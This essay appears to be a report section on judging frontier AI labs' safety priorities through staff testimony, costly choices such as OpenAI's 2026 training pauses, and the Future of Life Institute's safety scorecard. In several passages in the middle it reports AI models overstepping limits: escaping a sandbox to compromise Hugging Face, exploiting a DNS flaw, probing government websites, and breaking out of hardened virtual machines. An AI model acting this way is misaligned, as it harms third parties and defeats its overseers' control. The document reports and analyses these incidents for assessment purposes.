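Movchan is a public relations firm, and striking survey results are a common way to get press coverage. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that the agency had pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with computer-generated faces. RiseGuide, a client whose app one of these personas had promoted, said it had not known. This doesn't prove that Movchan invented or distorted its poll, but a firm that deceived journalists about who was writing to them should not be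 trusted about its data without evidence. Without good evidence about the sample, the 82% should not be used as an estimate for frontier labs.

### What it can cost to speak

The fear of losing equity is easy to understand. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of public trading in November 2026, and later fell towards $1 trillion. An employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have held shares worth about $17.6 million that day. Staff usually earn their shares over several years, so someone who loses their job also loses the shares they have not yet earned.

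In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision on shares, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares, and that it should never have been in the documents. The company then released most former staff from the promise.

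Agreements like these distort the evidence even if the company never enforces them. Former staff are a natural source of information about a lab because they no longer depend on it for a salary. If they stay silent because they signed an agreement, outsiders may assume they were content, and nobody can correct for an agreement that is secret. Statements by people who left OpenAI before May 2024 therefore probably understate how critical they were.

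Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter in 2024, six of them anonymously. The Hill quotes their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked the labs not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risk. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they also wanted protection from retaliation.

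If a lab drops its ban on criticism but still requires confidentiality, former staff are free to call it reckless but not to say which test it skipped or when. This pushes public testimony towards general alarm and away from the specific events that an assessor most needs to know about.

Staff also have to consider whether the company could trace a leak to them. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and gave it news articles to find out who had seen the leaked information. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which lists the case, attributes the story to one person familiar with the matter. Even if the story is exaggerated, an employee who has read it may hesitate to include a distinctive anecdote in a survey comment.

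These pressures affect some staff more than others. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for talent has raised pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their scarcity gives them great leverage. Many criticize company strategy freely online. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly attacked. Researchers also claim some credit for OpenAI's growing support for regulation, although the company attributes its positions to the progress of its technology. A junior tester without that leverage may find it much riskier to speak, so the public statements of famous researchers are a poor guide to how safe other staff feel speaking up.

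### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees. It told reporters that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

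OpenAI did not name the three employees, but the Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes several of these posts. On 10 September, Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

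The public facts fit both OpenAI's explanation and a suspicion that it enforced its rules more strictly against critics. Any lab has good reason to control information about its most capable models, and employees can both criticize their employer and break its rules. To settle the question, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who had not criticized it.

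The effect on other staff depends on what they believe about the case. Some may conclude that public criticism invites retaliation. Others may accept the company's account and conclude that they can post opinions but not share details with outside evaluators. The second group would still become less useful to an assessor. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance of dissent has limits.

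An outsider could look for a chilling effect by counting critical posts by OpenAI staff before and after 1 October and comparing the change with the change at another lab. If the weekly number fell from 50 to 20 at OpenAI but only from 50 to 45 at Anthropic, that would suggest some OpenAI staff had stopped posting criticism. Other news would affect the totals, and public posts would not show whether staff had also stopped raising concerns internally. An anonymous survey with the same questions before and after would give better evidence.

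### Anonymous sources in the press

Insiders who want to avoid these risks often talk to journalists anonymously. AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. It says it documented more anonymous cases in that year than named cases in nearly a decade.

The count is rough. AIWI's overview attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. Some cases have little to do with safety, such as the slow progress of a data-centre project. Some of the insiders were government officials rather than lab employees. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

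Even a perfect count of cases would not show which labs handle safety best. OpenAI may appear often because it treats safety badly, because it has many staff and more reporters covering it, or because its people are more willing to talk. None of the 16 cases is about Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could mean that their staff are content or that they are afraid to speak. AIWI found that all six of its published named cases had some effect on the company, but a disclosure that achieved nothing is less likely to become well known.

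Individual cases can be more informative than the total. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. According to AIWI, the outside testing organization METR corroborated their account. Their claims about dates and model versions can be checked against records, and eight sources are less likely than one to be pursuing a private grievance.

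*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the labs' unreleased models had become so powerful, and so hard to control in internal tests, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

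Two dozen people are enough to show that a serious dispute exists, but not how many of their thousands of colleagues agree with them. Readers also cannot tell how many of the two dozen work on safety teams, whose members are probably more worried than average.

The fear about profits is a prediction, and so far the companies have kept these models from the public. Both labs answered it by pointing to their conduct. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. The claim about the delay is the strongest of these replies because it describes a past action that records could confirm.

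### A letter that staff could only sign

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They mainly feared that AI systems would speed up AI research until nobody could understand or control the results.

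*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a text copy of the list of signatories captured that day, has 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Willison reports that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. This is by far the largest body of testimony from lab staff.

However, a petition records only agreement. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been on holiday or been afraid, so the share of staff who signed does not measure the level of support. The wording was also easy to endorse, because tools for slowing down later require little sacrifice from a lab today. Agreement with "my lab should delay its next model by six months" would have shown much more about how staff rank safety against their employer's success.

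Signing carried little risk at some labs. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and that its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A signature from an ordinary Meta employee is therefore better evidence of conviction than one from an Anthropic employee.

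Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous despite this executive support. They may have feared their managers, future employers or online abuse, or they may just dislike publicity. Asking them why would be useful, because an employee who wants anonymity even when agreeing with the chief executive is unlikely to feel safe disagreeing with one.

Critics doubted the signatories' sincerity. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected established labs of trying to keep out competitors. Sinofsky's point applies to Amodei, but not to a junior engineer with no power to stop anything. The signatories partly answer him by arguing that no company or country will slow down alone. They may be right, but a lab can also use that argument to express great concern while changing nothing until its rivals do.

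### When alarm is the expected answer

At a lab that prides itself on taking risk seriously, social desirability bias can lead staff to exaggerate their concern, because a worried answer shows that they understand what is at stake and belong there. Research on safety surveys mostly assumes the opposite bias, in which nuclear workers, for example, please their managers by saying that the plant is safe.

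Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab where employees who warn of catastrophic risks from AI are repeating the company's own position. Its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. When Anthropic went public, its president, Daniela Amodei, praised its "safety-first" culture, and the company warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

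Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how this complicates the evidence. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left in September 2026 with a public statement that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He gave up his job to say this, and in November he joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

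Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's statement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said that concern rises with seniority and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. They mainly confirmed that the danger is real and unsolved, which is a different claim from Coxon's central accusation that neither company is acting responsibly.

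Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more valuable than his probability, because machine-learning researchers in general express similar fears. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But few companies preparing to sell shares would want a senior employee to say publicly that the company has no solution to its most serious problem. If he could say so without punishment, that is some evidence that senior staff at Anthropic can speak up, but not that the company delays a model when they do.

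Suppose that 80% of staff say AI could cause a catastrophe, both at labs where safety usually takes priority and at labs where it usually doesn't. Hearing this from an employee doesn't help an outsider tell which kind of lab it is. Now suppose that 50% of staff at the first kind of lab, but only 10% at the second, can name a release that managers postponed last year because of a failed test. If an employee names one, the odds that the lab is the first kind rather than the second increase fivefold.

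Coxon's comparison of his two employers suggests the problem is real. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in how much was at stake for civilization. Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, the two labs differed greatly in how worried their staff were but much less in what they did. At Anthropic, worry had even become a reason to move fast, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the more important it seems that the careful company builds it first.

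This is only Coxon's impression, and he had already decided to leave both companies. The contrast also seems overstated, because Balesni and other OpenAI researchers have expressed fears very similar to those at Anthropic. Coxon did not publish a list of decisions that would let anyone compare how the two labs behave under pressure.

Growth may also change which answer staff feel expected to give. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety. If newer staff care more about the share price than the founders' early recruits did, a future survey might find less alarm. That could mean the lab had become less careful, or only that fewer people felt obliged to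 sound worried. To find out which, an interviewer could ask employees, worried or not, what the lab has given up because of such worries.

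## Costly choices as evidence of a lab's priorities

Outsiders can sometimes find out what a lab has given up for safety from records of its release dates, budgets and political donations. These records don't depend on how anyone chooses to answer a survey. A revealed-preference indicator measures priorities using choices like these, which require giving something up.

### From shopping baskets to release dates

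The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 because he wanted to explain what people buy without guessing at what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the one she bought. In symbols, buying basket *x* at prices *p* reveals a preference for *x* over *y* if

*p* · *x* ≥ *p* · *y*

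which means that *y* would have cost no more. Suppose she has $10 and buys four loaves at $2 each and two apples at $1 each. Three loaves and four apples would also have cost $10, so she seems to prefer the basket she chose. Six loaves would have cost $12, so her choice is no evidence about whether she would have liked six loaves better.

A lab's choice is evidence of its priorities only if the lab could have chosen otherwise. If a lab has enough chips either to finish testing its current model or to start training the next one, starting the training shows something about its priorities. Postponing a release because chips arrived late doesn't, since the lab had no alternative.

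Unlike a shopper whose purchases an economist studies, a lab also has a reason to mislead observers. It knows that regulators, investors and potential recruits are watching, and it may do things to look careful. So an act is evidence that a lab cares about safety only to the extent that a lab that cared less would have been less likely to do it.

### How far one act should move a belief

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Call a lab careful if safety usually wins there when it conflicts with revenue or release dates, and careless if it usually loses. Then

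odds that the lab is careful, after the act = odds before × P(act | careful) / P(act | careless)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the outsider starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the lab is careful.

| Act | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the lab does it | Belief if it doesn't |
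|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |
| Delaying a profitable release | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% | 42% |

Publishing a framework gives an outsider very little evidence that a lab is careful, because most careless labs publish one too. Refusing to publish one would be strong evidence of carelessness. A delay is strong evidence of care, but a year without delays is only weak evidence of carelessness, because many careful labs will have had no reason to delay anything.

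The circumstances of an act can greatly change these numbers. If a government orders every lab to delay, careful and careless labs will both do so, so the ratio is 1 and the outsider learns nothing. Two independent delays, each with a ratio of 6, would raise a 50% belief to 97%. But if both were responses to the same scandal, the second would add much less evidence than the first.

### What an outsider could count

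The most obvious indicator is the share of computing power that goes to safety, because every team at a lab wants more computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised one safety effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. No frontier lab regularly publishes an audited figure for the share it actually devotes to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the closest recent number. It estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored inference (running a model rather than training it).

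That 20% is relative to the computing power used by the monitored work, not the whole company's. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's total, monitoring would use about 5% of the total. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason, but an increase means little without the starting level. If a lab doubles its safety computing while its total computing triples, the share going to safety falls by a third.

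The share of staff working on safety has the same weakness, and it also depends on who counts as safety staff. A lab of 5,000 people could report 3% if it counted only its 150 alignment researchers, or 10% if it also counted 350 people who moderate content and answer complaints. Labs do not publish staff numbers on a common definition, so differences between their totals would mostly reflect how they label jobs.

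An outsider can count a lab's research papers without its help, but has to decide which ones are about safety. Safety's share of the papers can also rise just because the lab publishes less of its other research. Suppose a lab publishes 40 safety papers and 160 others in one year. The next year it does the same research but withholds 120 of the other papers to keep its methods from competitors. Safety's share of its published papers rises from 20% to 50%.

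A useful measure of testing time is the number of days testers have with the final version of a model before its release, together with the share of planned tests they finish. No one regularly publishes these figures. Press reports fill some of the gap. In a 2025 report, for example, eight insiders said that OpenAI had cut its evaluations from months to days. Testing may also take less time because it is better automated, and extra time doesn't help if the tests cannot find the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

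Delays and pauses are more informative if someone records what stopped, for how long, and what the lab would otherwise have done. The current data come from company announcements and leaks, so they omit unreported delays and, more seriously, tests that nobody delayed a release for. Withholding a model from the public is also a smaller sacrifice than it looks if the company keeps using it. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which brought the company prestige without a release.

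A lab's priorities can also be seen in how it allocates scarce capacity. After tightening its security in August 2026, OpenAI had to move its research runs into better-protected systems, and many runs had to wait. It says it moved safety and alignment work first, whereas a lab in a hurry to ship would have been tempted to use a different order. An assessor could check OpenAI's account against the dates on which each project restarted. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also adopted a rule requiring staff to pause a training run or evaluation immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm about a model's behaviour is false. An assessor could use the number of unresolved alarms, and the share that led to a pause, to check whether staff follow the rule when it interrupts an expensive run.

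When people leave a lab's safety team, some giving up a great deal of money, their choice shows their own priorities. It is also evidence about the lab, because they know what happens inside it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI: its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had spent less than a year there; its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; Joshua Achiam, who had formerly led its mission alignment team; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Four senior departures are worth investigating, but they don't establish a departure rate, and labs do not routinely publish one.

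An analyst could measure departures by dividing the number of people who left a safety team in a year by the number who were there at the start, then comparing the result with other teams. Suppose 12 of 60 safety researchers leave (20%), while the rate elsewhere in the lab is 15%. That is only three more departures than the 15% rate would predict, and chance would produce at least 12 about 18% of the time if safety staff were no more likely to leave than anyone else. People's reasons for leaving also matter. Jacob Coxon made an accusation when he resigned from Anthropic, but other researchers leave to start companies. A low rate may also mean only that people are waiting for their shares.

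Executive pay criteria would show what the board is prepared to pay for. The key comparison is between how much money executives lose if safety goes badly and how much they gain from a successful release. If $1 million of an executive's bonus depends on safety and a launch would add $50 million to the value of her shares, the bonus is unlikely to change her decision. No comparable figures exist across the labs. US rules require listed companies to disclose how they pay their top executives. These rules now cover Anthropic, but according to Nolan, OpenAI's plans to sell shares had slipped towards 2027. A badly designed criterion could do harm. A bonus for having no incidents rewards people for not reporting them, as industrial firms found with injuries.

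Lobbying and political donations have the best official data. US companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter, and super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited sums, must name their donors. But while lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on, the company doesn't have to state which side it took. If one lab spent $1 million to pass a safety bill and another spent $1 million to weaken it, both would report the same total.

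### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume.

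On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, its safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

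OpenAI then sped up again. It later told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) dates Astra's release to 3 September, 27 days after the slowdown began.

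On a generous reading, OpenAI did what a careful lab should do by applying its own rule to its most valuable product, despite being in a weak commercial position. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts OpenAI's revenue for April to June at $6.7 billion and its operating loss at $12.3 billion, compared with revenue of more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

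Sceptics can point to how limited the pause was. It covered only some of the training and lasted two weeks, and Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that only later releases would be affected. Some commentators quoted by Liu suspected that the pause was marketing. Others wondered whether labs might start using "paused for safety" as a convenient explanation for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the two apart. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it originally planned to release Astra, so the release might have been delayed by a month or not at all.

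OpenAI's revenue had grown by about $1 billion from the previous quarter. If the pause had delayed all of that growth by two weeks of a 13-week quarter, the company would have lost roughly $150 million a quarter, or about 2% of its revenue. The cost could be higher if customers moved to a rival, or much lower if other work filled the gap. On these assumptions, the pause was a real sacrifice, but a company with only moderate concern for safety could afford it.

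Training normally starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, and most reinforcement learning comes later. OpenAI could therefore have started training the new model on 28 August and still kept its word, with the large reinforcement-learning run on hold. Even so, one might have expected a lab that believed its safeguards were lagging behind its models to wait longer before starting a stronger one.

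Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab would have paused in August with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.4. The pause would raise a reader's belief that the lab is careful from 50% to 67%. Suppose also that, having paused, a careful lab would have started a stronger model by the end of the month with probability 0.6 and a careless one with probability 0.9. Including the new model lowers the belief to 57%. Readers can substitute their own numbers, but counting only the pause would be a mistake.

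The September pause was broader and less expected. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach outside services. OpenAI halted training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. An Associated Press story, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, a few hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

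Radar Digital reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, so it must have stopped around 20 September, about five days before the disclosure. If so, OpenAI stopped before the public pressure began, which is better evidence of its priorities than stopping in response to that pressure. However, it may have known by then that it would soon have to disclose the incidents.

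OpenAI seems to have used the time for real security work. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training into offline environments and having its strongest models attack them. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had less reason to search so hard for flaws in its defences, or to publish them.

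Outsiders had to take OpenAI's decision to resume training on trust. On 28 September, while training was still stopped, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI resumed training three days later and announced the restart three weeks after that, on 23 October (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). An assessor with access to the company's files could ask for the documentation behind the restart and check its date.

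### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's best evidence of this kind is a delay to pretraining for security reasons, which its spokesperson mentioned to Mills. The timing strengthens the evidence, because delaying pretraining pushes back every later stage, unlike waiting for a convenient launch date once a model is trained.

But the spokesperson named neither the model nor the length of the delay, and was replying to criticism. Security also protects the company's own property. A stolen model would certainly help a competitor, whether or not it helped a terrorist, so even a lab with no interest in public safety would delay training for a while if it thought thieves could copy the result. A three-month delay would be much more impressive than a three-day one, which would be routine maintenance. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the planned and actual start dates.

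The rest of its record in 2026 is mixed. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and a senior product manager told Axios the lab was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. In February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

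In August, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. On a generous reading, Anthropic had prepared better and had less to fix. A sceptic would reply that a lab in a race would also conclude that its existing safeguards were enough. A decision not to pause is consistent with either explanation. Assessing the quality of the safeguards could show which is right, but that takes technical expertise and access to the models.

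### A late endorsement and a cancelled donation

OpenAI's political conduct in 2026 is similarly hard to interpret. Its staff say the company used to resist regulation and the candidates who supported it. Curi reports that by October OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, "at the 11th hour", a California bill on independent auditing. Greg Brockman had also dropped his plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group.

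On a generous reading, these changes were substantive. An auditing law would give outsiders access to information that the company currently controls, and few companies volunteer for that. OpenAI's explanation, that its technology is advancing quickly, fits the summer's incidents. The shift may also have reduced OpenAI's influence. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the company was no longer seen as a leader on policy, although a White House official called it an incredible partner.

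The reason for scepticism is timing. Supporting a bill early, when it might fail, can help it pass and exposes the company to an obligation it could have avoided, whereas supporting it at the end may change only the company's reputation. Curi's sources say that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were concentrating on shaping the rules in their favour. With invented numbers, a careful lab might have a 0.30 probability of supporting a bill early and a careless lab 0.05, the same as for the delayed release. The probabilities of last-minute support might be 0.70 and 0.50, so seeing it would raise a 50% belief that the lab is careful to only 58%.

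A researcher could choose between these readings by comparing the bill's text before and after OpenAI's objections. If the company endorsed the bill only after legislators had removed the auditors' access to unreleased models, for example, its support would be weak evidence that it prioritises safety. If the main requirements had survived, the endorsement would look more like a genuine change of mind.

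Brockman's decision is even weaker as a costly signal, because cancelling a donation saves money. The word "another" in Curi's report implies he had already given. That earlier gift is the costly act, and it suggests he wanted what the group was working for. He gave up some political influence by dropping the second gift, and perhaps some goodwill among the group's other backers, in exchange for peace with OpenAI's researchers. The money was his own, so neither decision is direct evidence of OpenAI's priorities as a company.

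If OpenAI's researchers deserve the credit they claim for its new positions, then safety-minded staff can change what executives do, which is useful to know about the lab's culture. But it doesn't follow that the executives themselves now care more about safety.

### Constraints, mixed motives and gaming

Unlike Samuelson's shopper, who decides alone, a lab makes decisions through bargaining among executives, researchers, investors and governments. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. A careful choice may therefore reflect limits set by others, and critics of revealed preference object that such a choice reveals nothing about the company's values.

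This matters less than it seems for predicting what the lab will do next. A company that is careful because its researchers insist on it will stay careful for as long as they have the power to insist. They could lose that power if AI systems take over more of the research and the lab depends on them less. Its record from 2026 could then become a poor guide to its behaviour. It therefore helps to ask, for each costly choice, who would have objected to the alternative and whether they will still have the power to influence the lab in two years.

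Safety spending is hard to interpret when the work also has commercial value. Customers want models that follow instructions, so research on making models obedient improves the product, and better monitoring catches models that cheat on their tasks. According to Nolan, executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. The more often the executives are right, the weaker safety spending is as evidence of their labs' priorities, because a purely commercial lab would spend the money too.

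This is a good reason to discount large parts of a safety budget, but it does not apply to every choice. Holding back a finished model, giving outside testers the right to publish bad results, or sharing a safety method with competitors brings a lab little commercial benefit, at least in the short run. An assessor could count only spending on choices like these. The total would be much smaller than the figure a company publicises, but probably more useful.

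Fear of liability can also explain a pause after an incident. If a company's software had just broken into someone else's systems, its lawyers would advise it to stop and investigate. If a careful lab would pause after a public hack with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.70 (both invented), seeing the pause should raise a 50% belief that the lab is careful to only 58%. A lab has less incentive to protect itself before outsiders know about the problem and after the headlines have faded, so a pause at those times is stronger evidence. OpenAI's September pause seems to have begun a few days before outsiders knew. Its decision to keep its largest run on hold beyond the two-week pause may be better evidence than the pause itself, but only if the run stayed on hold for some time afterwards.

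Another objection is that labs can game these indicators, and the problem gets worse as more people use them. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If investors started to rank labs by the share of computing power they give to safety, a lab at 5% could report 10% by reclassifying its content filters and security scans as safety work, without changing how it uses its computing power.

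A delayed release is harder to fake than some other indicators, because a lab that wants credit for a three-month delay has to lose three months of sales, whatever its motive. But a lab could still claim that a delay was for safety when it would have happened anyway, for example because of a bug or a shortage of chips. Labs could prevent this by giving an outside body each model's planned release date and list of safety tests before testing begins, and recording the reason for every later change. The same record would show when a lab released a model on time with tests unfinished, which no lab has an incentive to announce.

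## Public scorecards of AI companies

An investor or a legislator would need months to follow the delays, departures and donations of nine companies, but they can use a scorecard instead. To make one, a group of outsiders collects evidence about each company, asks experts to judge it and publishes a grade. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies.

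### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff used 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a company's models before release. They grouped these into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from documents the companies had published. They also emailed the nine companies a survey of 35 questions, which five answered.

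Seven outside reviewers, most of them university researchers, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The indicators had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a grade on a single indicator that another reviewer ignored. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged these within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

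| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | No |

The two decimal places suggest more precision than the method can support. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed. Suppose four reviewers graded each domain, and their grades typically differed from the average by 0.7 points. The standard error would be 0.35 for a domain and about 0.14 for the overall score, or more if the same reviewers were harsh on a company in every domain. On those assumptions, Anthropic is clearly ahead of Meta and probably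 ahead of OpenAI, but Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to show which is better.

The top three companies' scores changed by at most 0.07 between editions. This is some evidence that the scores are reliable, but the panel was largely the same, so it may only mean that these reviewers' opinions didn't change much.

The overall score contains very little information about culture. The closest indicator, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", is one of four in the governance domain. If reviewers weighted the four equally, it would make up about 4% of the overall score, and raising it from an F to an A would add only 0.17 points. The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model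 performs in use.

### A policy, its quality and the record

The whistleblowing indicators are more useful than the overall score because they separately cover whether a company has published its policy, how good the policy is, and what has happened to people who spoke up.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute's staff judged quality by rating all nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most drawn from international standards. The items include whether former employees are protected and whether someone who reports a problem can appeal the outcome. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while no other company scored above 1.0. Google's unpublished policy scored about as well as the two published ones, partly because the company had described it in survey answers.

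When staff found no information on an item, they gave it 0. All nine companies got 0 for a policy on how long to keep whistleblowers' reports. A company of Google's size likely has such a policy, so some of these zeros probably mean only that the company didn't disclose it.

By the institute's standard, a company with a good record has at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. This is a sensible standard if most staff respond to the survey. But none of the nine companies' entries cites such a survey, so the reviewers had to judge culture from lawsuits, leaks and press reports.

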